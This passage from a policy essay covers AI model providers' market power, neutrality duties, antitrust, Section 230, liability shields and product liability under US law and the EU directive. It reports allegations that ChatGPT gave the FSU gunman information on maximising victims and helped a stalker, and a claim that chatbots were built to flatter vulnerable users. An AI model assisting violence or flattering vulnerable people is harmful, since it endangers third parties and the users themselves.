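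| Share of business spending on model APIs | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% | 31% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% | 55% |
| Google | 7% | 21% | 9% |
| The three together | 69% | 88% | 95% |

OpenAI lost its lead within two years, and Google lost more than half of its share in one. Such shifts are unusual in a market with an entrenched monopolist. At the same time, the three companies' combined share rose from about two-thirds to nearly the whole market.

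Other surveys put OpenAI first. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, asked executives at 100 very large companies and found that OpenAI received about 56% of their spending. Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in OpenAI, so each investor's survey found a company it had invested in ahead. The samples also differed, since this survey left out coding start-ups, which use Claude heavily. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports which platform businesses mainly use to build agents. OpenAI had 33%, Google 24% and Anthropic 11%. A regulator that wanted to cover only dominant providers would first have to choose among such measures.

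Wang and colleagues found that 81% of the large companies in their study were testing or using at least three model families, so many customers have an alternative at hand. But few seem to switch outright. *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (Menlo Ventures, 2025) reports that only 11% of 150 technical leaders surveyed in mid-2025 had changed provider in the past year. Unlike the six-person firm, a few buyers are large enough to bargain. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, cites a report that two customers supplied about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

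Cheap open-weight models are a more serious challenge to the monopoly premise. They account for 19% of business usage but only 4% of spending, according to Menlo Ventures' 2026 estimate. Their share of spending understates their importance because they cost so little. Patience argues that they can hold down other providers' prices without winning much of the market. If so, a provider that overcharges for routine work will lose that work.

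They seem to hold prices down less for the most demanding work. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) shows that in July 2026 list prices for a million tokens of output ran from $4.25 for a Meta model to $50 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Some buyers evidently thought the best model was worth nearly twelve times as much. Rivalry among the leaders also affects what customers are offered. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes Anthropic taking a hard line on discounts, and OpenAI taking advantage of this by offering customers more flexible terms.

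Ramzanali and Rajan use the term "serial monopoly" for a market in which one short-lived leader follows another. They think this could be worse for deployers than an ordinary monopoly, because small advantages in a fast-moving field can grow into lasting control. They add that if models become better than people at improving models, one company's lead might become permanent.

Even a temporary lead can matter a lot in the coding market. Tully and colleagues estimated that Anthropic had 54% of that market in late 2025 and OpenAI had 21%. A company whose coding tool lost access to Claude could not wait a year for another provider to catch up. The claim about lasting control has less support so far, since OpenAI had the biggest early advantage and lost it.

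Spending on coding applications has shifted towards the providers. Menlo Ventures estimates that sales of the providers' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the market grew 2.9 times to $10 billion. That raised the providers' share from less than a quarter to about 70%. Independent companies were still growing quickly, so nobody had shut them out. But the totals don't show whether customers preferred the providers' products or whether the providers gave them better access to models. Published rules on speed and priority would help outsiders find out, which is an argument for the draft's transparency clause even if the rest goes too far.

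### Scarce computing and the incentive to invest

Limited capacity, which Kaplan raises, is a real difficulty for an equal-access duty. When a provider has too few chips, some customers will get less than they want. Under the draft, the provider could raise its prices, limit everyone's use or sell priority openly, but it could not put its own application first. It might object that it built the data centre for that application. But a provider can also use scarcity as an excuse for favouritism. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an FTC investigation which found that a large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for leading chips to serve a partner that provided models. Without records of who received what, a customer cannot tell whether a shortage or deliberate disfavour limited its access.

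Opponents of access duties usually argue that companies invest less when they must share what they build. The argument is strongest against rate regulation, which could limit what a provider earns from a successful model. A neutrality rule lets the provider set its own price and removes only the extra profit from favouring its own applications. That profit may still be large, given how fast providers' coding sales have grown. Because the draft does not require anyone to offer an API, a provider could also avoid the duty by keeping its best model for its own products, which would leave deployers worse off than they are now.

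If a provider had to sell to every customer, a rival could train its own model on the provider's answers, a practice called distillation, and copy some of the provider's model's abilities for much less than they cost to develop. A workable rule would probably have to let providers forbid distillation and act on good evidence of it. It is harder to say whether they could also refuse a customer because of who owns it, as OpenAI did with Cursor.

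Deployers also invest, and they may invest less if a supplier can end their business at short notice. According to State of AI, Cursor's chief executive said his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be neutral infrastructure. He also said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Using several providers gives some protection, but a small firm may not be able to afford it.

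A ban on discrimination could also weaken price competition. OpenAI can currently win a customer from Anthropic with a private discount. If it had to publish the discount and offer it to every similar customer, it might not offer it at all. With only three main sellers, each could also watch and match the others' published prices. Congress could reduce this risk by allowing discounts to anyone except a provider's own affiliates.

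### Whether antitrust law would be enough

Existing antitrust law would do little to help a company like Windsurf. The Sherman Act's ban on monopolising a market applies only to a company that has monopoly power or is dangerously close to it. In *Alcoa* (1945), Judge Learned Hand thought 90% of a market was enough, 60% or 64% was doubtful and 33% was too little. Anthropic had about 40% of API spending in 2025. Even if Windsurf had persuaded a court to treat coding models as a separate market, Anthropic's share would have been a little over half.

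American law also lets even a monopolist choose its customers in most cases. The U.S. Supreme Court found an exception in *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three ski mountains had ended a joint ticket with the owner of a fourth, then refused to sell that rival lift tickets even at full price. Windsurf's situation was similar in that it offered to keep paying for Claude. But in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the Court placed *Aspen Skiing* at or near the outer limit of liability, and lower courts have seldom gone beyond it.

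Antitrust cases are also slow. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that rules set in advance are likely to work better than lawsuits afterward, and Windsurf's experience supports their argument. Cognition bought the company ten weeks after the first reports of its sale to OpenAI, while a monopoly case normally takes years. A neutrality statute would have helped only if some agency could have ordered Anthropic within days to keep supplying Windsurf. The draft leaves Congress to decide which agency would enforce it and how.

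## The case for holding users responsible and shielding providers

If a neutrality statute had forced Anthropic to keep supplying Windsurf, Anthropic would still have had little control over the programs that Windsurf's customers wrote. Some people argue that a provider should therefore not be liable for harm that such programs cause. They want the law to regulate how people use a general-purpose model rather than the company that supplies it.

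### Why the user should answer

A model has no particular purpose until somebody gives it one. An explanation of how door locks work can help a locksmith, a novelist or a burglar, and the provider usually can't tell which of them is asking. The law already governs what each of them does with the explanation. Burglary is a crime however the burglar learned about locks. A doctor who carelessly prescribes a dangerous dose is responsible for it whether the figure came from a textbook or a chatbot. Unlike the provider, the doctor has met the patient and is better placed to judge whether the dose is safe.

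Advocates of a shield also worry about how far liability would reach. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favours limits on lawsuits, published a warning by two lawyers who cite the American opioid litigation. Local governments sued drug makers and pharmacies for the costs of addiction, including addiction to street drugs that those companies never sold. The lawyers expect similar suits that link a popular application or AI product to a social problem with many causes. A rule that held only the person who chose the harmful act liable would prevent such suits.

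Fear of liability could also make a provider withhold useful answers. Suppose a provider earns a tenth of a cent from each answer about medicines, each answer is worth ten cents to users, and one answer in a billion causes an injury that costs $2 million. A billion answers are then worth $100 million to users but only $1 million to the provider. If the provider has to pay for the injury, it loses $1 million by answering and would do better to refuse the whole subject. It could also charge a fifth of a cent more per answer, which users would pay if they knew what the answers were worth to them. The argument is therefore strongest for free services and open-weight models, whose providers cannot easily pass the cost on to users.

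*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, observes that American innovation has often come from fields with limited liability, including Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone towers and internet services. Two of these arrangements are less generous to companies than they sound, because Congress gave victims another source of compensation. The federal government runs a compensation programme for people seriously injured by Covid vaccines, and launch companies generally have to insure against injuries to the public.

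Holding users responsible makes most sense when the user meant to do harm, but the woman who asked about the allergy tablet was trying to avoid it. If the provider were shielded, the cyclist could still sue her and the six-person firm, but a court might find that the woman had behaved reasonably, and the firm might have no money.

### Shields for services that pass on or store material

In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, an online service, as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it removed offensive ones. Congress did not want to discourage companies from moderating, so a year later it passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider."

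Section 230's main condition is that the information came from someone else, and the shield can apply even when the service knows about the content. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court applied it even though a man had repeatedly told the company about hoax advertisements that carried his phone number. Section 230 does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims, and some courts also exclude harm from a service's own design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents whose children died in a car crash sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. Their claim did not depend on anything a user had posted. Plaintiffs in the current litigation over social media addiction want to extend this reasoning. Their lawyers at Gupta Wessler (2026) argue in an appeal brief that Section 230 blocks only claims based on a publisher's duty not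 to publish unlawful content.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 created a separate safe harbour for copyright, which limits damages against companies that transmit, cache, host or link to infringing material. To qualify, a company must have a policy of ending repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances and reasonably carry it out. A host must also remove infringing material promptly once it knows about it.

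Cox, a cable internet provider, lost this protection in 2015. Techdirt's *The Details Of Why Judge O'Grady Rejected Cox's DMCA Defense* (2015) quotes the judge as saying that once Cox knew of customers who blatantly or repeatedly infringed, "the responsibility shifted to Cox to terminate their accounts". Techdirt objected that many accusations of infringement are false and that losing internet access is a severe penalty. On appeal, Cox argued that only people a court had found to be infringers should count. Sunstein's *Cox Communications Makes Its Mark as the First Major Cable Provider* reports that the judges rejected this, noting that some customers had admitted infringement to Cox's staff.

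The EU's Digital Services Act gives three kinds of service immunity on different conditions. A "mere conduit", such as an internet access company, is immune if it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the information. A caching service, which stores temporary copies to speed up delivery, must leave the information unaltered and delete its copy when it learns that the original is gone. A host is immune for material its users store until it knows that the material is illegal, and must then act quickly to stay immune. The Act bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor on any of these services, but courts can still order them to end an infringement.

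A model would fail the conditions for conduits and caches because it does not return the text it receives. The hosting rule might protect a provider that stores a deployer's files, but no user had stored the answer about the allergy tablet.

### Shields for tools that customers misuse

American courts have also protected companies whose customers misused an ordinary tool or service. These cases limit secondary liability, which is responsibility for someone else's wrongdoing.

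In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because viewers used it to copy broadcasts. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It held that a company may sell copying equipment capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later. Sony had no dealings with its customers after the sale, whereas a provider that offers API access handles every request.

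A company can lose this protection through its own conduct. Grokster and StreamCast distributed free file-sharing software and tried to attract former users of Napster, a music-sharing service that courts had found to be assisting infringement. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court held that a company is liable if it distributes a device with the aim of promoting infringement. The companies' failure to develop filters was evidence of that aim, but would not have been enough by itself to make them liable.

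The Court returned to the subject in March 2026, in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sued Cox over customers who shared music illegally, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* reports that Cox received 163,148 notices of infringement and ended service to 32 subscribers. An appeals court thought that continuing to serve customers Cox knew would infringe was enough to make it liable. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended the service for that purpose. A copyright owner can show this intent by proving that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it.

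All nine justices ruled for Cox, but Justices Sotomayor and Jackson would have left room to hold a company liable for aiding and abetting infringement. Stites & Harbison's *No Contributory Liability for Online Service Providers Merely for Providing Services* explains that they also thought the majority had weakened the copyright safe harbour. If an internet company is not liable for customers it knows are infringing, it has less reason to remove them to qualify for protection.

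In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, Mann expects lawyers to cite the ruling in disputes over AI that goes wrong. The ruling would help a provider most when a user uses a general-purpose model to copy someone else's work, and less when the model outputs a copyrighted passage that the user didn't ask for, because the provider may have infringed the copyright itself.

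In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of one of the 39 people Islamic State killed in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the terrorist group post and recruit. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the companies had not aided and abetted the attack. They had offered the group the same service as everyone else, their recommendation systems treated its posts like other content, and they had not knowingly given substantial help to this attack. The Court left open the possibility of a different outcome if a company provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells something so dangerous that supplying it to a terrorist group would itself count as assistance. A provider that gave a known terrorist group a model able to help design a pathogen might fall within the second exception.

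The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 shields gun manufacturers and sellers from most civil suits over the unlawful misuse of their guns. A suit can still proceed if the company knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns and the violation caused the harm. The act also preserves claims against sellers who supply a gun to someone likely to misuse it, and some claims over defects.

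Mexico tried to use the exception for lawbreaking by accusing American manufacturers of aiding dealers who illegally sold guns to people buying for drug cartels. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) the Court unanimously rejected the suit. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted, and failing to police independent dealers was not enough. Mexico also thought the companies had aimed military-style guns with Spanish-language names at cartels, but those guns appealed to lawful buyers too.

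A similar statute for AI could protect a provider when someone used its model to plan a murder. It would not obviously protect the provider from the cyclist's claim, because the woman used the health application for its intended purpose. The rulings on secondary liability also do not settle whether a provider is liable for its own carelessness, because a person can be negligent without intending that anyone break the law.

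### When the model writes the answer

The services in most of these cases carried or stored other people's material, or sold a tool that people used to copy it, whereas a model composes text. Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information. Several parties can therefore be responsible for the same words, and a company that helped develop them loses its immunity for them.

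Courts often ask whether the company materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. In 2008, the Ninth Circuit held that Roommates.com, a housing website, had helped develop discriminatory listings because it required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. But the site kept its immunity for what users wrote in an open comments box.

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes models that reproduce source text word for word, condense it, or attribute invented statements to a real source. The Section 230 test could give a different result for each. For example, if a newspaper's website falsely reports that a court convicted a pharmacist of diluting medicine, a model asked about her could quote the report, summarize it, or attribute to the newspaper a claim it never published.

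If the model finds the article and quotes the false sentence accurately, the provider has a good claim to immunity. The newspaper created the statement, and the model did roughly what a search engine does when it displays an extract. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit protected Google even though an automatically shortened search result had made a man appear to have been convicted of indecency with a child. The pharmacist could still sue the newspaper. The newspaper could also sue the provider for copying the article, because Section 230 does not bar copyright claims.

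A summary is harder to classify. If the model rewrites the story without changing its meaning, the provider can argue that the harmful allegation came entirely from the newspaper. The pharmacist can answer that the model generated every word of the summary, so the provider is responsible "in part" for creating it. The provider's position is much weaker if the article said that prosecutors had accused her and the summary says that a court convicted her, because the model would have added what made the statement defamatory.

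A fabricated claim has no outside author. If the model made up the pharmacist's conviction, neither the newspaper nor anyone else supplied it. Listing sources under the answer would not help if none of them contained the claim. The allergy-tablet advice probably belongs here too, unless the model was repeating a web page's mistake. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that someone had accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law, without relying on Section 230.

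Providers can reply that the user's prompt shapes the output. This is persuasive when a user writes, "Tell my neighbours that the pharmacist dilutes her medicine, and make it sound official," because the lie came from the user and the model added grammar and tone. But someone who asks only whether the pharmacist is trustworthy has supplied no allegation. A prompt can show that the user is also responsible for an answer, but the provider still contributed to it.

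The same reasoning applies to deployers. If the six-person firm had written in its system prompt that all allergy tablets were safe with muscle relaxants, the provider could argue that the mistake came from the firm. An instruction to be brief and reassuring would be weaker evidence against the firm, because the model could have followed it and still advised her not to drive.

At the 2023 oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI can generate content that goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's, and that Section 230 would not protect it. The Court decided the case without ruling on that point. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), written by lawyers for the National Law Review, argues that a Section 230 defence is very unlikely to succeed in the current chatbot suits because the plaintiffs are challenging how companies designed the chatbots. They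 don't need to show that every sentence came from the model if they can show that the company built it to flatter vulnerable users.

### The Florida State University suits

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student who had exchanged some 13,000 messages with ChatGPT. The family of Tiru Chabba, one of the dead, sued Ikner and OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Martin (2026), in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, reports that state authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT's responses included information on guns, ammunition, and the time and place that would produce the most victims.

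In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that it could not have known what the shooter was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI faced three more suits over the same shooting. In October it told the court that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company also denied that ChatGPT is a product.

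Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) defended OpenAI on the facts. Ikner had asked about suicide, attempts to assassinate the president and what would follow a mass shooting at his university. Most people who think about suicide never shoot anyone, and a student who feared a shooting might also ask what would follow one. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal.

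This defence is stronger for each message than for all of them together. A question about the busiest hour at the student union is usually innocent, but it looks different when the same account has also asked about guns and mass shootings. OpenAI could reply that very many people ask worrying combinations of questions, and that reporting them all would expose innocent users to the police. Pointing out that the information is public doesn't fully answer the family either, because their lawyers say that ChatGPT did more than a reference book does. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* quotes their argument that Section 230 does not apply to a product that reasons and communicates directly with users, "versus being a passive repository".

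In a separate case, a woman says she gave OpenAI much clearer notice. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes her allegations that the company restored her stalker's account the day after cutting it off, and apologised to him. She says she then sent a detailed report of how he was using ChatGPT to harass her, and that OpenAI called it "extremely serious and troubling", promised action and did nothing. If these allegations are true, a shield with a notice condition, like the EU's rule for hosts, would not protect OpenAI from her claim. It might still protect the company in the Florida case, where the plaintiffs rely on what OpenAI should have noticed for itself.

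Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. State law punishes anyone who "aids, abets or counsels" a crime as if that person had committed it, and he said ChatGPT would face a murder charge if it were a person. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* reports that he admitted being in "uncharted territory". Prosecutors would normally have to prove that someone intended the crime to happen. Intent is much harder to prove against OpenAI than negligence, for reasons similar to those in *Taamneh*.

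### Immunity in return for disclosure or safety work

Section 230 probably does not cover most of what models write, so providers that want a reliable shield need a new statute. Hyperdimensional considers doing nothing risky for them, because judges can expand liability without a legislative vote. The essay suggests two possible bargains. Developers could accept a central regulator in exchange for immunity or firm limits on liability. Alternatively, an industry or public body could set best practices, and companies that followed them would have a safe harbour. A start-up could ignore those practices, but it would have to rely on insurance.

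Under the essay's preferred system, AI agents negotiate contracts for companies and their customers, and providers that take part are shielded from tort claims. A reader objected that this doesn't address the main problem of what a negligent developer owes a stranger with whom it has no contract. The proposal allows contracts to include compensation for third parties, but that would help the cyclist only if the law required it and set a fair amount.

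Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced a narrower bill, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil claims over errors when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products to serve clients. The professional would remain responsible for using the AI properly. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, which summarises the model's training, testing and limits, and a specification of how the model should behave. The developer would also have to tell professionals about known failures and keep these documents up to date. The protection would not cover recklessness, fraud or wilful misconduct.

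The RISE Act is closely in line with the argument about users, since its immunity applies where a trained professional uses the model to serve a client. If a pharmacist had consulted a model and then given the wrong advice about the allergy tablet, the pharmacist would have had the knowledge to catch the mistake and probably the insurance to pay for it. The woman using the six-person firm's application had no pharmacist or doctor to check the answer, so the immunity would not apply.

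A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers from claims over the largest disasters. It defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The developer of a very expensive model would not be liable for such a harm if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

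Supporters can argue that no company could pay for a catastrophe on that scale, and that published safety plans are more useful than the threat of a lawsuit that would bankrupt it. Hyperdimensional also doubts that liability alone does much to prevent extreme risks, because managers tend to avoid thinking about them. But publishing a plan is a weak condition if the plan is poor, and the bill would excuse a developer that was negligent but not reckless.

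Experience with Cox suggests another problem, which is that a conditional shield changes a company's behaviour only if the company expects to be liable without it. The Illinois bill would therefore encourage safety reports most if courts were otherwise ready to hold developers liable for disasters.

Hyperdimensional mentions nuclear power as a model for catastrophic risk. Congress limited reactor operators' liability in 1957, but it requires them to carry insurance, and since 1975 they have also had to pay into a shared fund after a serious accident. The Illinois bill would limit who pays without creating a fund for victims.

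## The case for treating models as products

A liability shield leaves injured people to recover from the user or bear the loss themselves. Product liability moves the loss to the company that made the product that injured them. American judges developed it for people hurt by complicated goods that were mass-produced by distant companies and that buyers could not inspect. Supporters of applying it to AI models think the models fit that description well.

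### Why makers became liable for defects

In the 19th century, an American injured by a product could usually sue only the business that had sold it to them. New York's highest court abandoned that limit in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), in which a man sued the manufacturer of a car he had bought from a dealer after one of its wooden wheels broke. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) notes that the change also let injured pedestrians sue. The cyclist therefore starts in a better position under product law than under carrier law, which kept its strictest duties for the carrier's own customers.

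*MacPherson* still required proof of negligence. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), waitress Gladys Escola was putting bottles into a restaurant refrigerator when one exploded in her hand. The California Supreme Court ruled for her because a jury could infer from the explosion that the bottler had been negligent. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought the manufacturer should be liable even without negligence. He reasoned that a manufacturer can anticipate some dangers and guard against them, while the public cannot. An injury may ruin one person, but the manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost over everyone who buys the product. Factory methods are also often secret, so a victim can seldom find out what went wrong.

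Traynor's view became California law in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman was shaping wood on a home power tool when the piece flew out and struck his forehead, because the screws holding it were too weak. Traynor, now writing for the whole court, held that a manufacturer is strictly liable if it sells a product knowing that buyers will not inspect it for defects, and a defect then injures someone. In 1965 a similar rule appeared in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow.

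Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues that the same reasons apply to AI. Providers sell one model to millions of people, so a single flaw can injure many of them, and providers are better placed than users to test for it. She also draws on the example of medicines, where trials cannot reveal every side effect before a drug goes on sale, and the threat of lawsuits gives its maker a reason to keep looking afterwards. She would like regulators to review AI models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs, and providers to be liable for harm afterwards. She thinks that until such review exists, lawsuits could produce some of the information regulators need to design it.

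Traynor's point about secrecy applies only partly to AI. Coca-Cola's bottler could in principle have found the crack in the glass, whereas a provider often cannot explain why its model gave a particular answer. That makes it harsher to require the cyclist to prove what the provider did wrong, but also weakens the assumption that the provider knows how to prevent the next error.

### Three kinds of defect and one allergy tablet

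A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as the crack in Escola's bottle. Liability for it is strict. These defects should be rare in AI because every customer normally gets the same weights. But if one data centre had loaded a damaged copy and the woman's question had gone there, the provider would be liable however carefully it had checked its equipment. An undamaged model that gives the right answer 999 times in 1,000 is harder to classify, since most models choose their words partly at random. The cyclist's lawyer might argue that the provider did not intend the thousandth answer. But every copy carries the same risk, so the fault looks like a design defect.

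A design defect affects the whole product line, and courts have two main tests for it. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. People who pay for a health application probably don't expect it to approve a sedating combination before they drive. Their expectations of the underlying model are harder to establish, because most have never heard of it and many know that chatbots make mistakes. The test can also favour a product with a bad reputation, since consumers expect less of it.

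Most American courts now use some form of the risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. Suppose people ask a provider's model ten million questions a year about combining medicines. One answer in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, and one in 100 of those causes an injury that costs $50,000, which makes ten injuries and $500,000 a year. A program that checked each answer against a database of drug interactions would cost one cent a question, or $100,000 a year, and prevent eight injuries, saving $400,000. A jury could well find that a design without the program was defective. But suppose the program also blocked one safe answer in 50, and each of the 200,000 blocked users lost two dollars' worth of time finding a pharmacist. That would add $400,000 to the program's cost, for a total of $500,000. Leaving it out would then look reasonable, because it would cost more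 than it saved.

In most states, liability for a badly designed model would be close to liability for negligence, although the court would judge the product rather than the company's behaviour.

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger that users would not notice. American courts generally ask whether the warnings were reasonable. If the provider knew that its model confused older and newer allergy tablets, it should have told the six-person firm, and the firm should have told its users. A notice at the bottom of the screen that AI can make mistakes would be a poor substitute for advice to ask a pharmacist before driving. No warning could have helped the cyclist directly, because she never saw the screen.

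### What an alternative design would be

Greenman could point to stronger screws as a safer alternative. The 1998 edition of the Restatement would require every plaintiff in a design case to show a reasonable alternative design that kept the product's benefits and reduced its risks. Sharkey reports that courts have not widely adopted this demanding version of the test, but it matters for AI because Congress may adopt it.

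Training sets the billions of numbers in a model, and no engineer can say which of them should have been different. The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, avoids this difficulty by defining design to include the choice of training data, as well as training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning. An alternative design could therefore be a different decision at any of those stages. The provider might have included more examples about drug interactions, or trained the model to ask which allergy tablet the woman meant.

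Plaintiffs could test some alternatives. An expert could ask the original model the woman's question 1,000 times, with the firm's system prompt, then do the same after extra fine-tuning. If dangerous answers fell from 30 to two and the model did no worse on other medical questions, the jury would have good evidence. It would be much harder to show what a different original training run would have produced. A new run could cost many millions of dollars, and the new model might make new mistakes. Plaintiffs will probably concentrate on fine-tuning and on checks around the model, which they can test cheaply.

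A rival's model that answered correctly at the time would be useful evidence too, though it might cost more to run or be worse at other tasks. The parties may also dispute the date of comparison, because the bill requires the alternative to have been available to the developer "at the time of sale or distribution". A provider supplies its model through an API every day, whereas a car leaves the factory once. If each day counts as a new sale or distribution, the provider has to adopt a reasonable improvement soon after it becomes available.

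The plaintiff's expert cannot run any of these experiments if the provider has retired the model and will not let the expert use it. Access to evidence may matter as much as the definition of a defect, and European law covers such access in more detail than American product law usually does.

### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It makes software a product whether customers download it or use it over the internet, and it treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. An injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

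A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, including users' predictable lapses of concentration, and any ability it has to learn after release. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for that behaviour. Listing every possible danger in a warning does not make an unsafe product safe.

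If the six-person firm sold its application in the EU, it would be the product's manufacturer, and the provider would probably be the manufacturer of a component. If a defect in that component made the application defective, the cyclist could recover her full loss from either company. If the provider were outside the EU, she could also claim against its importer or authorised representative.

The provider has a defence if the defect came from the design of the firm's application or from the firm's instructions. A system prompt asking for short, reassuring answers would support this defence. The firm could reply that a safe model would mention drowsiness even in a short answer.

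Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes its manufacturer. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. A firm that downloads an open-weight chatbot and retrains it to diagnose illness could meet both conditions. Fine-tuning through a provider's own API does not shift responsibility in the same way, because the provider authorises the change and so keeps it within its control.

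Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product, but not if the defect came from software they still control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A provider that serves its model through an API keeps that control after release.

Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, such as a bottle exploding in normal use.

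Another presumption seems to have been written with AI in mind. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Someone suing over an AI system can show this difficulty without explaining how the system works. The company can rebut every presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, though countries may exclude this defence. The defence might cover a previously unknown kind of model error, but not one that researchers had already described in published work, even if the provider had never read it.

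Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover a firm's lost sales or discrimination. National law cannot cap the amount, and no contract can limit what a company owes the injured person, though the provider and the firm can still divide the cost between themselves. The woman's decision to drive would not reduce the cyclist's claim against either company, but it might reduce the woman's own claim for her broken wrist.

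The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university published a model on those terms and the six-person firm built it into a paid application, the firm, not the university, would be liable for the model's defects. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that publishes weights to attract customers for its cloud services. Supplying software in exchange for money or, in most cases, personal data counts as commercial. Some open-weight licences also restrict use of the model, so the software may not count as "free" under the exemption.

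The directive applies to products released from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to govern older ones. An old model can come under the new rules if an update substantially modifies it.

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. Reed Smith lawyers Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) found in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. The Bundestag passed Germany's law in October, according to the coalition press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. A directive does not bind private companies by itself, so claimants in a late country may have to rely on older law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

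The national versions also differ. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that Finland's draft omits the defence for undiscoverable defects. Lanphear and colleagues add that Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from the rule about difficulties of proof, which may make the rule easier to use. They expect claimants to look for the most favourable country.

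The European Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules for AI companies. A leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act mostly regulates companies before harm occurs and gives someone like the cyclist no claim for damages.

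### The AI LEAD Act

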